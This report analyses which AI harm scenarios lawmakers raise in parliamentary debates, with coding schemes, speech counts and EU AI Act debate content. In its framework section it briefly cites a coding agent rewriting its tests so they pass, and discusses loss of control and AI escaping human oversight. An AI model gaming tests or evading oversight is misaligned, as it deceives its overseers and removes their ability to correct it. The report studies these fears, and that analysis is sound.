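# Which AI Failure Scenarios Legislators Invoke: Debates in the European Parliament, the UK House of Lords, the US Congress and Brazil's Senate

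## What counts as an AI failure scenario, and how can one be read from a transcript?

Legislatures around the world are debating whether and how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a list updated monthly, covered 68 countries in May 2026. Much of the debate consists of short stories about things going wrong, such as a faked video, a biased hiring program, a chatbot that harms a child, or a machine that nobody can switch off. Members tell these stories to argue for or against a law, so their choice of story probably affects which harms the law addresses.

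The cases come from four legislatures. The European Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the European Union (EU), which has had a general AI law, the AI Act, since August 2024. The House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament, revises bills and questions ministers. The US Congress holds much of its discussion of AI in committee. Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill in December 2024, which then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies.

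### Scenarios and threat models

A failure scenario is a description of events in which the building, use or misuse of AI leads to harm. It can be as short as "AI will take our jobs", which includes a cause and a harm. "AI poses risks" does not qualify because it describes no event. Legislators also warn that regulating AI would cause harm, such as censorship or lost investment. These warnings need to be counted separately because the harm in them comes from the law, not from AI.

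A threat model is a researcher's account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and how large the harm could be. A legislator may say, for example, that criminals clone the voices of people's children to steal money by telephone, and that is a complete scenario. A researcher modelling the same threat would also want to know how much recorded speech the cloning needs, whether software can conduct the call as well, how many calls one gang could then make in a day, and at what point a bank could still stop the transfer. These details matter because the fraud might fail, or a rule might stop it, at any step. A speech in a short parliamentary debate lasts about three minutes, so it is more useful to look at how much of a threat model the speaker's scenario contains than to expect a complete one.

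### Four families and seven domains

Safety researchers commonly sort threat models by what goes wrong and by whose intention, if anyone's, lies behind it. Researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind set out one such division in 2025, with four families:

- Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about. The voice-cloning fraudster is an example.
- Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A programmer tells a coding agent to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests.
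- Mistakes are harms that an AI system causes by getting something wrong, with neither a person nor the system aiming at the result. A model that learned from one hospital's scanners misreads images from another hospital's and misses tumours.
- Structural harm is harm that no single person or system intends, arising from competition, dependence or the spread of AI through society. Every hospital in a region comes to rely on one supplier's scheduling system, the staff forget how to manage without it, and one day it stops.

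Misalignment and mistakes are easy to confuse, since both look like a machine doing the wrong thing. As a rough test, a failure is a mistake if better information would have fixed it. Images from the second hospital would have helped the scanner model, whereas the coding agent already had all the information it needed. Loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system, usually appears as the extreme case of misalignment. It would be a structural failure, though, if a society got there by handing over one decision at a time.

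Some of the harms that worry legislators most sit awkwardly in these families. When a teenager grows attached to a chatbot and then comes to harm, perhaps nobody intended it, the system may have had no aim of its own, and it is not obvious which answer was the "mistake". The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled from many existing lists of AI risks, offers a finer division into seven domains:

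1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The chatbot case belongs under human-computer interaction, which covers over-reliance on AI and the loss of people's own agency. But the Repository puts misalignment and ordinary malfunction together in its last domain. The four families separate them, so it helps to use both lists.

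*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) has already compared lawmakers' words with the Repository. It searched for official AI committees in all 50 US states, found them in 31, and coded the 18 committee reports that existed. The reports discussed benefits more than risks. Their treatment of risks was mostly cursory and matched the research literature only in part. They tended to list risks in isolation, while researchers stressed how technology and social setting interact. Unlike a committee report, which many people revise until they agree on it, a transcript records disagreements and who said what.

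### How faithful the records are

A plenary debate is open to all members of a chamber. Under Rule 204 of the European Parliament's rules of procedure (2023), later renumbered Rule 210 (European Parliament, 2025), the "verbatim report" of such a debate keeps each speech in the official language the speaker used. An English quotation from a speech in Polish or Portuguese is therefore a translation, and the force of a metaphor may come partly from the translator. Members have five working days to correct the typescript of their own speeches, and the President may delete speeches by members who spoke without the floor or exceeded their speaking time. According to the Parliament's *Debates and Video* page, staff process the texts before publishing them, and the order of publication may differ from the order of speaking, so readers may need the video to tell who was answering whom.

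In the UK the official report is Hansard, which covers both the Lords Chamber and Grand Committee, a second room where any peer may speak. Hansard describes itself as "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. *Unfit for Hansard?* (Feldman, 2025) quotes a fuller definition from Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, which says the report "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". However, Feldman describes a Speaker of the Commons announcing in 2008 that two remarks members had made from their seats would be removed from the permanent record, and notes that there is little research on how often this happens in the UK.

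The question for short debate is a form of debate found only in the Lords. A peer puts a question to the government, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies. There is no vote. The House of Lords Library may publish a briefing beforehand, as it did for the short debate of 8 January 2026 on keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable". Thirteen people spoke in that debate, which lasted 52 minutes.

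At hearings, invited witnesses testify before a committee and members question them. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) says that witnesses in the US Senate usually file written testimony at least a day ahead, read out a short version and then take questions. The printed volume may also contain the full written statements, answers that witnesses sent in afterwards, and letters from people who did not attend, so a search of it can turn up scenarios that nobody spoke aloud. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), let members and witnesses make grammatical or technical changes to their own remarks if the substance stays the same. Amer's *A User's Guide to the Congressional Record* (2008) describes the same standard for floor speeches in both houses, and lists a separate section of the Record, "Extensions of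 Remarks", for material that supplements the spoken debate.

UK select committees publish their evidence separately from Hansard, sometimes before anyone has checked it. For example, the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) carries a notice that it is uncorrected and that anyone who quotes it should say so.

Brazil's Senate publishes *notas taquigráficas* (shorthand notes) of its sittings. The notes for 10 December 2024 (Senado Federal, *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária*, 2024) come from an office whose name translates as the Secretariat for Parliamentary Recording and Drafting. It is prudent to assume that this office tidies speeches about as much as Hansard's editors do.

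Editing on this scale does little harm to the study of scenarios, because cutting a repetition will not turn a story about deepfakes (AI-made images, sound or video that falsely show a real person) into a story about jobs. It distorts word counts more, since "extinction" may appear only once in the transcript when the speaker said it three times.

### Members, witnesses and ministers

All these records mix the words of people who hold different jobs, and a comparison of what legislators invoke has to separate them.

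Committees invite witnesses, often to present one particular danger, so testimony is evidence of whom the committee chose to hear. A witness's scenario counts as a member's only when a member takes it up. The same rule is needed outside hearings. At a sitting of the Senado Federal (2024) on 11 June 2024, the chair gave the floor first to invited guests, including the government relations director of the Brazilian software companies' association and the coordinator of a network of public-security observatories. A careless count would attribute both guests' concerns to senators.

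Each speaker's category depends on the role in which they speak, regardless of the seat they hold. A minister speaks for the government, usually in reply to others. When Lord Leong acknowledged the possible risks of "artificial superintelligence" on 8 January 2026, he was answering for the UK government on a subject that others had raised. Counting him as one more worried peer would be wrong, even though he is a member of the House of Lords.

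A member may speak words that someone else wrote. Committee staff, for example, often draft the questions that senators put to witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service. These questions are still worth counting, because the senator chose to ask them, but they may not reflect the senator's personal convictions.

### Six entries for each passage

A passage is a stretch of speech that describes one course of events, so a single speech can hold several. For each passage the coding scheme has six entries:

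1. The harm: what goes wrong, and for whom.
2. The cause: the person, company, state, AI system or general trend that the speaker blames.
3. The route: the steps that lead from cause to harm. Many speakers will give one step or none, and a blank is a finding too.
4. The scale: a number of people, a sum of money, a place, or the whole of humanity.
5. The status: whether the event has happened, is a forecast or comes from fiction. If an AI system misbehaves in a laboratory test, the misbehaviour has happened, while the disaster it might foreshadow is still a forecast.
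6. The stance: whether the speaker asserts the scenario, quotes somebody else's or dismisses it.

Automatic word searches handle stance worst of all the entries, because a search for "killer robots" finds both members who fear them and members who call talk of them a distraction. The status entry separates invented events from real ones. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, used the film *Ex Machina* to illustrate a point about switching machines off, so his example should be recorded as invented.

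The scheme records what speakers claimed but does not assess whether they were right. Applying it requires judgment, so two careful readers might divide the same speech at different points.

### One speech, coded in full

Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green Party peer, spoke for about three minutes in the short debate of 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). She began with "some scepticism". She said there was a great deal of hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she described as "so-called human-level intelligence", and that a growing number of experts believed large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would never reach it without some form of physical embodiment. Her main subject was resilience.

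She then described a power cut in Berlin. The previous Saturday, 45,000 households had lost electricity, along with some 2,000 businesses, four hospitals, 74 care homes and 20 schools, and many were not reconnected until Wednesday. She also cited a warning from a think tank, the Council on Geostrategy, that cutting about 60 undersea cables could stop 99% of data flows. Neither example involves AI, as she said herself of the power cut, so neither is an AI failure scenario. She used them to show that the infrastructure AI systems depend on can fail.

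AI first comes up in connection with Northumberland, a county in the north of England. The government was paying the council there to try out a flood prediction service for six river catchments prone to flash floods, which ordinary warning models handle poorly. Bennett acknowledged that AI might be the answer, then gave several ways it might not be.

| Scenario | Harm | Cause | Route | Scale | Status | Stance |
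|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flood service goes dark | Floods without warning (implied) | A power cut, a network failure or an attacker | The service needs electricity, data flows and working computer systems | Six catchments | Forecast | Asserts |
| Someone corrupts the data | Unreliable predictions (implied) | A person who tampers | False data go into the system | Not given | Forecast | Asserts as a possibility |
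| The model is out of date | Poor planning decisions, "a lot of money at risk" | A gap between the data and a changing world | The system misjudges new weather, ageing populations or lost trust in authority | Not given | Forecast | Raises as a question |
| People defer to the machine | Local experience counts for less | Overconfident heads of AI programmes | People treat a computer's judgment as infallible | General | Already happening | Asserts |

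Bennett's doubt about human-level AI needs its own row, with "dismisses" under stance and nearly every other column blank, because she never described what such an AI might do. A search for "AGI" would have grouped her with the peers who raised it as a danger.

Three of the four families appear in the speech. The outage and the habit of deference are structural, because both result from dependence. The outdated model is a mistake. Tampering with the data comes closest to misuse, although it arguably doesn't qualify, because the saboteur attacks an AI system rather than using one. Misalignment is absent, which fits her opening doubts.

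Bennett traced an unusually complete route for a three-minute speech, from power station to prediction service to riverbank. She never quite said that homes would flood or that people would die, so the table marks the harm as implied. Lord Leong's reply mentioned neither Berlin nor Northumberland. The minister's stance is best left blank, because he ran out of time, which is different from dismissing the point.

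### Choosing the debates

No published study seems to cover these four legislatures together, so this comparison uses a small set of debates. For each legislature, it includes at least one debate from 2023–24 and one from 2025–26 in which AI was the main business. These debates show which harms members raise when AI is the subject, but not how often AI comes up. Larger counts of parliamentary speech measure that better.

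Brazil fits the rule least easily because the main debate moved from the Senate to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate did its main work on the AI bill in 2024. The Inter-Parliamentary Union records that the Chamber set up a special committee on AI in May 2025, which began public hearings that June.

Splitting the debates into two periods helps separate differences between countries from differences between years. Suppose a European Parliament debate from 2023 focused on facial recognition and the Lords debate of January 2026 on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field. That would not by itself show that the British worry more about losing control, because the peers had new material, including a warning about AI escaping human oversight that the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, had given only weeks before. Members of the European Parliament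 might have quoted something similar had they met on the same day. Comparing debates from 2023–24 only with each other removes most of this problem, and a gap between two legislatures that appears in both periods is more likely to be real. It is still weak evidence when each period has only one or two debates.

The agenda and date of a debate can both mislead a reader of the transcript. The question before the Lords on 8 January was about control, so peers were bound to talk about control, just as a hearing on chatbots and children will produce scenarios about them. Timing can matter down to the week. A power cut hit Berlin five days before Bennett spoke, so she would have needed another example if the debate had been in December.

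## How much do parliaments talk about AI, and which harms lead the counts?

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), the largest recent count of parliamentary speech about AI, draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments. About one speech in 60 touched on AI in early 2026, up from one in 94 in 2023. Members who described AI as a threat to work talked mostly about lost jobs and income. This result doesn't show how often members raised those harms compared with harms unrelated to work, because the researchers coded only speeches that connected AI to work.

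### From 1.5 million speeches to 5,317

The speeches run from January 2023 to April 2026 and come from 33 countries, including Brazil, the UK and the US. Chueri and Törnberg left out procedural remarks and everything the chair said, but kept speeches by ministers as well as ordinary members. They then narrowed the collection in two stages.

They started with a word search, using broad lists of terms for AI, automation and related technologies in many languages. The lists were broad on purpose, because a later stage could remove irrelevant speeches but not recover ones the search had missed. The search produced 19,411 candidate speeches, or 1.3% of the total.

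A large language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then processed each candidate speech in its original language and classified whether the speaker connected AI to work. It kept 5,317 speeches, of which 3,076 made a direct connection, for example through wages, tasks or staff monitoring. The rest made a looser one, through productivity or the capacity of public services. The model also labelled whether the speaker treated AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done about it. It was not given the speaker's party, although a speech can easily reveal it.

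Chueri and Törnberg checked these judgments against 728 human-coded observations. The lead coder read 538 speeches, and the model's answers matched the lead coder's 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.947. A second person read 190 difficult speeches that the researchers had selected, including borderline cases and rare responses. On these speeches, agreement fell to 85.8% and kappa to 0.679.

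For the finer labels they used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. The model scored about 0.89 on threat and opportunity in both sets. On what speakers wanted done, it scored 0.88 in the main set and 0.83 in the difficult one. These are good scores, but they measure how well the model labelled text, not how many relevant speeches the word lists missed.

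### How fast the talk grew

Candidate speeches rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of candidates that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. In every thousand speeches, the number that touched on AI therefore rose from about 11 to 17, and the number about AI and work rose from about two to nearly six. As a share of all speeches, speech about AI and work tripled, while all other speech about AI grew by roughly 30%. Work accounts for about three-fifths of the growth in speech about AI.

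AI and work together take up well under 1% of parliamentary speech, though the share varies widely between countries. Taiwan and Singapore gave the subject the largest share of their debates. Speakers in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy leaned more than most towards treating AI as a threat, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly towards treating it as an opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg advise caution with national rankings because parliaments differ in how they debate and keep records.

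### Lost jobs lead among the threats to work

Among speeches that described AI as a threat to work, the content divided as follows:

| Topic | Share of threat content |
|---|---|
| Job displacement and income insecurity | 53.1% |
| Control of workers, such as monitoring by software | 19.5% |
| Falling behind in the AI economy | 14.8% |
| Skills gaps | 12.5% |

These shares are less reliable than the labels behind them. The model had written a short English summary of each speech. Chueri and Törnberg used software to group similar summaries, then read examples from each group, named the groups and merged those that overlapped. Repeated runs produced nearly the same groups, but the researchers checked only the broad labels against human coding and treat the groups as an aid to interpretation. The four shares also add up to almost 100%, which leaves no room for rare worries, and a speech about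 both dismissal and surveillance is counted in only one group.

"Falling behind" is hardly an AI failure scenario, because the harm comes from having too little AI, and a member who raises it may well want faster adoption. Without that topic, job and income loss would make up about 62% of the threat content.

Parties talked about AI and work by similar amounts, but what they said differed greatly. Among radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten described a threat and fewer than one in three described an opportunity (a speech could do both). Greens also described threats more often than opportunities, but by a smaller margin. Social democrats mentioned the two about equally often. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities in 80–86% of such speeches and threats in about a third.

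Members of radical-right parties mostly talked like mainstream conservatives rather than stressing the threat to jobs. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for these parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind fit the radical right's existing themes better than labour protection does. Parties in government were somewhat more optimistic than parties in opposition, even after controlling for party family, country and year. The study counts ministers together with ordinary members, so it probably makes parliaments look a little less worried than their backbenchers are.

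Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2% of all the responses speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Compensation was a broad category that included unemployment insurance, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income. It was still the least common response, even though the most common fear was losing one's income.

Chueri and Törnberg's explanation is that there may not yet be a large, stable group of people who have lost out to AI and can organise around compensation. Another possible explanation is that many members see training as the answer to job loss. In one 2025 speech, for instance, the UK's Labour Party acknowledged that AI would displace workers and offered free AI training. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, compensation should come up more often once job losses are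 visible.

When speakers called for regulation, they most often wanted to protect copyright, the creative industries and the media (36.1% of this content). Safeguards against job displacement came next at 27.2%, then regulation designed to leave room for innovation at 23.7%. Rules on management by algorithm, platform work and human oversight came last at 13.0%, although control of workers was the second most common threat. Chueri and Törnberg derived these shares by the same grouping method, so the same caution applies.

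### What the study cannot show

Only 27% of the candidate speeches (5,317) are about work. The other 14,094 include speeches about AI in other contexts and some that the broad word lists caught by accident, and nobody has coded the harms in them. The 53.1% for lost jobs is therefore a share of threats to work, not of all the fears about AI that members expressed.

Even if all 5,317 speeches had described a threat, which is certainly an overestimate, only about 2,820 would have been mainly about lost jobs and income. Any other harm, such as deepfakes or facial recognition, would match that total if it accounted for a fifth of the uncoded speeches. Lost jobs may still be the leading fear, but these data are not enough to establish that.

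The choice of chambers also limits the figures. Chueri and Törnberg focused on plenary debates in lower houses and single-chamber parliaments. The figures therefore cover the UK House of Commons and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, but not the House of Lords or Brazil's Senate. They also exclude the European Parliament, which is not a national parliament, as well as the US Senate and all US committee hearings.

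The labels are also coarse. The study counts a member as describing a threat whether she reports that a call centre in her constituency has dismissed 200 people or predicts the end of paid work. It doesn't record how large the feared harm is or whether it has already happened, so it can't show whether members' fears are becoming more extreme or only more frequent.

### Older counts of mentions

Other researchers have counted mentions of AI in legislatures for longer, mostly by searching for a phrase. The best-known source of these counts is the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), mentions of AI in the Congressional Record more than tripled between the Congress of 2017–18 and that of 2019–20, well before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

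Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has the newest worldwide figures, based on a search of legislative records in 75 countries and territories for "artificial intelligence" in the local language. Each session counts as one mention, no matter how many members used the phrase. Mentions rose 21%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and the 2024 total was more than nine times that of 2016.

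This method favours parliaments that publish a lot. Spain led in 2024 with 314 mentions, ahead of Ireland with 145 and Australia with 123. The year had 262 weekdays, so the Spanish figure probably includes committee sessions as well as plenary ones. For China, the only document counted each year is the premier's report on the work of the government. The European Parliament is not on the list, and the database listed for Brazil belongs to the Chamber of Deputies, not the Senate. The Index, like Chueri and Törnberg's study, therefore omits two of the four legislatures compared here.

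The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry witnesses made up 13% of the total in 2017–18 and 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while the share from universities fell from 26% to 15%. The chapter has no worldwide count of mentions of AI, and its witness numbers measure how much attention Congress gave to AI and whom it chose to hear, not which harms anyone feared.

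*Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, an undated University of Helsinki blog post by Ajda Pretnar Žagar, describes an analysis of UK parliamentary speeches from 2015 to July 2022. It found 1,025 speeches that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". More than 250 of them came from 2018, the year of a debate on a House of Lords committee's report about AI. But AI was also close to a catchphrase that year, and many members just listed it with other new technologies. When the research team grouped the sentences that mentioned AI into four topics, they got health care, data protection, Brexit and industry.

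A topic about the risks of AI appeared only in a second collection, 501 speeches from December 2022 to April 2024. Members probably did talk more about risk in this period, since the UK hosted an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But the team built the second collection differently, from debates with AI in the title. Members who come to debate AI probably say more about its dangers than members who mention it in passing, so part of the change may come from how the team chose the speeches.

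### Why a count of mentions is not a count of fears

Two hypothetical chambers each sit ten times a year. Chamber A holds one long debate on AI, in which 30 members speak. Of these, 24 warn about deepfakes and six say the danger is exaggerated. Chamber B never debates AI, but at every sitting one member praises a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

| What the researcher counts | Chamber A | Chamber B |
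|---|---|---|
| Sittings that mention AI | 1 | 10 |
| Speeches that mention AI | 30 | 10 |
| Speeches that warn of a harm from AI | 24 | 0 |

By the AI Index's method, Chamber B talks about AI ten times as much as Chamber A, but by number of speeches A leads three to one. Neither measure shows that only speakers in A expressed fear about AI. Searching for "deepfake" comes closer, but it returns all 30 of A's speeches and so wrongly counts six sceptics as worried.

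The Helsinki team had a similar problem with real speeches. Among the words that appeared near "AI", they found "data" and "use" close together, but they had to go back and read the speeches to tell whether members wanted data used more, less or with greater care.

Keyword searches can overstate how much a source discusses AI and its risks, as a study of Swedish newspapers shows. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023 and found 318, but only 74 were about AI. Of those, 31 argued about a concrete, near-term risk, 11 about a hypothetical or existential one, and 32 did not have risk as a core argument. So only 42 of the 318 hits, or about one in eight, were arguments about risk. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on hypothetical or existential risk, so the number of articles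 also overstates how many people raised it.

In the Swedish study, politicians wrote 14 of the 74 opinion pieces. None of the 14 was about long-term risk, and most did not argue about risk at all. The published breakdown by type of author does not quite add up, so the smaller numbers are approximate. Opinion pieces also differ from speeches because editors choose which ones to print. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that politicians were voicing the fears of extinction that were prominent in newspapers in 2023.

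Bruinsma and colleagues relied on human readers partly because they had briefly tried Gemma, a small Google model, and found its classification of risk unreliable. Two years later, Chueri and Törnberg got good results from a much stronger model on a somewhat easier question, whether a speaker presents AI as a threat to work or an opportunity. Deciding whether risk is the core of an argument takes more judgment, as does noticing that a speaker describes a danger only to dismiss it, so a model that does well on the easier question may not do well on these. Researchers can test a model on the harder questions in the same way, by comparing its answers with those of people who have read the speeches.

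For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a single researcher read the testimony from six US Senate hearings, which had 21 witnesses and lasted 15 hours, looking for shared narratives rather than particular words. This method is slow and would be impossible for 1.5 million speeches, but it can distinguish a fear from a passing mention.

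## What do members of the European Parliament warn about?

Members of the European Parliament warn most often about surveillance. On 13 June 2023, 55 of them spoke about the AI Act, and 22 named surveillance, usually by the police or the state, as something to fear or forbid. Five raised the possibility of people losing control of AI. Four mentioned lost jobs, the most common work-related threat in Chueri and Törnberg's count of those raised in national parliaments.

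That debate took place the day before the Parliament voted on its position for negotiations with the national governments. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), also includes ten written statements, as well as speeches by two members of the European Commission, which had proposed the law. The counts below exclude these statements and speeches.

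The Parliament held a second debate on 12 March 2024, after the negotiators had agreed on a final text. It approved the text the next day by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The 2024 counts cover only the 17 members who spoke on the Act from the turn of the radical-right Identity and Democracy group (ID) onwards, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024). They leave out the groups that spoke earlier and the rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through the Parliament.

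The other groups at the time were the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal Renew Europe, the Greens, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and The Left. Members outside any group are called "non-attached".

| What the speaker feared | June 2023 (55 speakers) | March 2024 (17 speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of the public or of workers | 22 | 8 |
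| Police having to do without AI | 11 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 11 | 0 |
| Europe falling behind or depending on big technology firms | 8 | 3 |
| Overregulation or censorship | 8 | 2 |
| Deepfakes, disinformation or manipulation | 7 | 4 |
| Loss of control or extinction | 5 | 1 |
| Lost jobs | 4 | 0 |

One speaker can appear in several rows, and even a mention of two or three words counts. A stricter standard would give smaller numbers, especially for surveillance.

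### Faces in a crowd

Most discussion of surveillance concerned remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance by comparing faces recorded by cameras with a database. The text before the Parliament in June 2023 banned its live use in public places but let police, with a judge's approval, search recordings for people suspected of crimes already committed. The EPP wanted exceptions to the live ban, and ten of its 16 speakers argued for them. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported that the debate confirmed a split on this point between the EPP and four groups: S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left.

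Jeroen Lenaers (EPP) used the example of a missing child to argue for exceptions to the limits on police use of facial recognition. Lenaers said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours, so every second counts. The story is one of the most complete in the debate, with a victim, a cause (a rule that keeps a tool from the police), a way the harm happens (lost time) and a number. It counts as a warning against regulation. The figure shows that speed matters, but it doesn't measure how often facial recognition would find the child in time.

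Patrick Breyer (Greens) replied that biometric mass surveillance had never found a single terrorist, and that up to 99% of its alerts pointed to innocent people. Neither member gave a source. Even accurate software can produce a figure as high as Breyer's. Suppose cameras scan a million faces in a day and ten of them belong to wanted people. The software spots all ten, but it also wrongly flags one innocent face in a thousand. The police then get about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000, or 99%, are false. The software has judged 99.9% of the faces correctly, so supporters and opponents could both cite accurate figures for the same system.

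Other opponents worried less about errors than about who would control the tool. Marcel Kolaja (Greens) asked members to picture the worst politician in their own country with a "remote control" for such spying. Rob Rooken (ECR) said he usually voted against EU laws but would support this one. He warned that an exception begins with terrorists and missing children, expands to serious crime and then to other suspects, and ends with everyone under surveillance.

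EPP members unintentionally gave Rooken's argument some support. Sergey Lagodinsky (Greens) used a "blue card", which lets a member question a speaker, to ask Andreas Schwab (EPP) whether he knew that Russian police had seized people in the street after cameras recognised them. Schwab answered that his group supported the ban on total surveillance and wanted only two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism. But Lenaers had already added "heavy criminals", and Geoffroy Didier (EPP) later added anyone suspected of an offence punishable by at least three years in prison.

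The EPP was not unanimous either. In a written statement, Sirpa Pietikäinen urged caution about facial recognition and warned of what could happen if extremists obtained the data or came to lead a country.

### Naming uses instead of telling stories

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, places strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as choosing whom to hire, requires openness about some others, such as deepfakes, and leaves most alone. In much of the June 2023 debate, members said where on this scale particular uses belonged. Dragoş Tudorache (Renew), one of the two lead rapporteurs, said he did not want mass surveillance, social scoring (ranking citizens by their behaviour) or predictive policing. Three other speakers named social scoring, and none of the four described a person whom a government had scored.

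Under the coding scheme, such a passage has a cause and an implied harm, but no route, scale or victim. Listeners in the chamber probably didn't need those details, since they were about to vote on the list. Kateřina Konečná (The Left) objected that the text would not automatically treat AI that hires or dismisses people, or admits them to education, as high-risk, a complaint that is easy to turn into an amendment. She also described the harm, a "corporate dystopia" in which employers track their staff's every step.

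The list follows from a principle many speakers shared, that risk lies in how people use AI and not in the technology, so a danger has to be tied to a use. Svenja Hahn (Renew), for example, said that face recognition is handy for unlocking a phone but has no place in the surveillance of public spaces. Few speakers raised harms that don't belong to any one use, such as mass unemployment, dependence on foreign suppliers and loss of control. Only Milan Uhrík (non-attached) and Clare Daly (The Left) mentioned warfare, which the Act does not cover, and both did so in passing.

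Members had also written part of the list themselves. Brando Benifei (S&D), the other lead rapporteur, named the practices that the Parliament had added to the Commission's proposed bans or was still fighting to add, including predictive policing, the scraping of face images from the web and emotion recognition in some settings. Because the debate was held on the eve of a vote, it cannot show whether members' fear of these practices led to their listing or resulted from it.

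Some speakers told stories. Petar Vitanov (S&D) described a Pentagon project in which eight soldiers had to slip past an AI system built to detect people. Some turned somersaults for 300 metres, others used cardboard boxes, and the system caught none of them. Vitanov concluded that criminals would always find a way to hide while innocent people suffered. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques (S&D) imagined an insurer refusing a customer because of the neighbourhood where they lived. By contrast, Edina Tóth (non-attached) read out a rhyming speech about the Act that an AI system had written, and it contained no scenario.

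### What members said about bias in committee

Members had more room to explain themselves in committee. Chiappetta (2023), in *Navigating the AI frontier*, studied the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, which had 34 full members, with Tudorache as chair, and held 30 hearings between September 2020 and March 2022. The study covers two hearings from autumn 2021, one on AI and bias and one on data strategy. Each had two panels of invited experts, and 24 members questioned them. Chiappetta grouped 42 statements by members under three themes (risk, bias and regulation) and examined how the speakers framed AI, using critical discourse analysis, a method of looking for assumptions about power behind the words.

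Almost every member agreed that AI can discriminate. The committee had not made bias a priority at first, but it held a separate hearing on the subject after experts raised it. At that hearing, Leitão-Marques said that training data may leave some groups out, but that racism and sexism can also come through when the data represent everyone. Elena Kountoura (The Left) said that the main problem was "the difficulty of detecting such bias" in systems whose workings nobody can see. Pernando Barrena Arza (The Left) cited cases from Austria and the Netherlands. Austria had scored unemployed people by their job prospects and used the scores to decide who got help first. The Netherlands had used algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and the penalties fell mostly on people in poorer neighbourhoods.

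These passages describe who is harmed and how, which most of the plenary speeches do not. In committee, Kim Van Sparrentak (Greens) asked whether some decisions should exclude algorithms altogether, so that a human would have to justify each one. In plenary, where she had far less time, she asked whether computers should predict who will be a fraudster from their address, their sports club and their parents' jobs. She didn't mention the Dutch case, though anyone who knew it would probably have recognised it.

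The clearest dissent came from Kosma Złotowski (ECR), who questioned whether an AI system's decision based on objective, well-organised data can count as discriminatory. Złotowski suggested that overriding such decisions could amount to manipulating the technology to suit a political view. Chiappetta contrasts this with the experts' testimony that both the data and the systems can be biased.

The study concludes that members see AI as both a risk and a source of innovation, distrust it, and have a limited understanding of it. It also finds that some members regard AI as sentient, but the evidence for this is thin. One example is a question from Gilles Lebreton (ID), who asked whether AI had become capable of creating its own selection criteria, and so its own biases. The question was reasonable, since machine-learning systems routinely learn criteria from data without a programmer writing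 them down, and they need not be conscious to do so. Two other members questioned whether AI could be called self-sentient, which is closer to doubting that AI is sentient than to believing it.

Chiappetta also argues that the Parliament's 2023 position on the AI Act stems directly from these hearings. The topics match, but Chiappetta does not trace any amendment to a hearing, and the Commission had published its proposal in April 2021, before either hearing.

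### Machines that nobody controls

Two weeks before the June 2023 debate, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. Benifei opened by saying that such alarms often came from the big technology companies themselves, whereas the Parliament was responding to risks that already existed. All five members who took that danger more seriously spoke for themselves, not for a group.

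Alexandra Geese (Greens) said that half the AI researchers in a 2022 survey had put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10%, and asked who would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. She argued that rules make flying safe and that the AI Act would do the same for AI. She also warned about disinformation, and gave a fuller account than anyone else of how the harm happens. She said that people use AI to produce misleading material in bulk, and that social media algorithms spread it faster than careful journalism.

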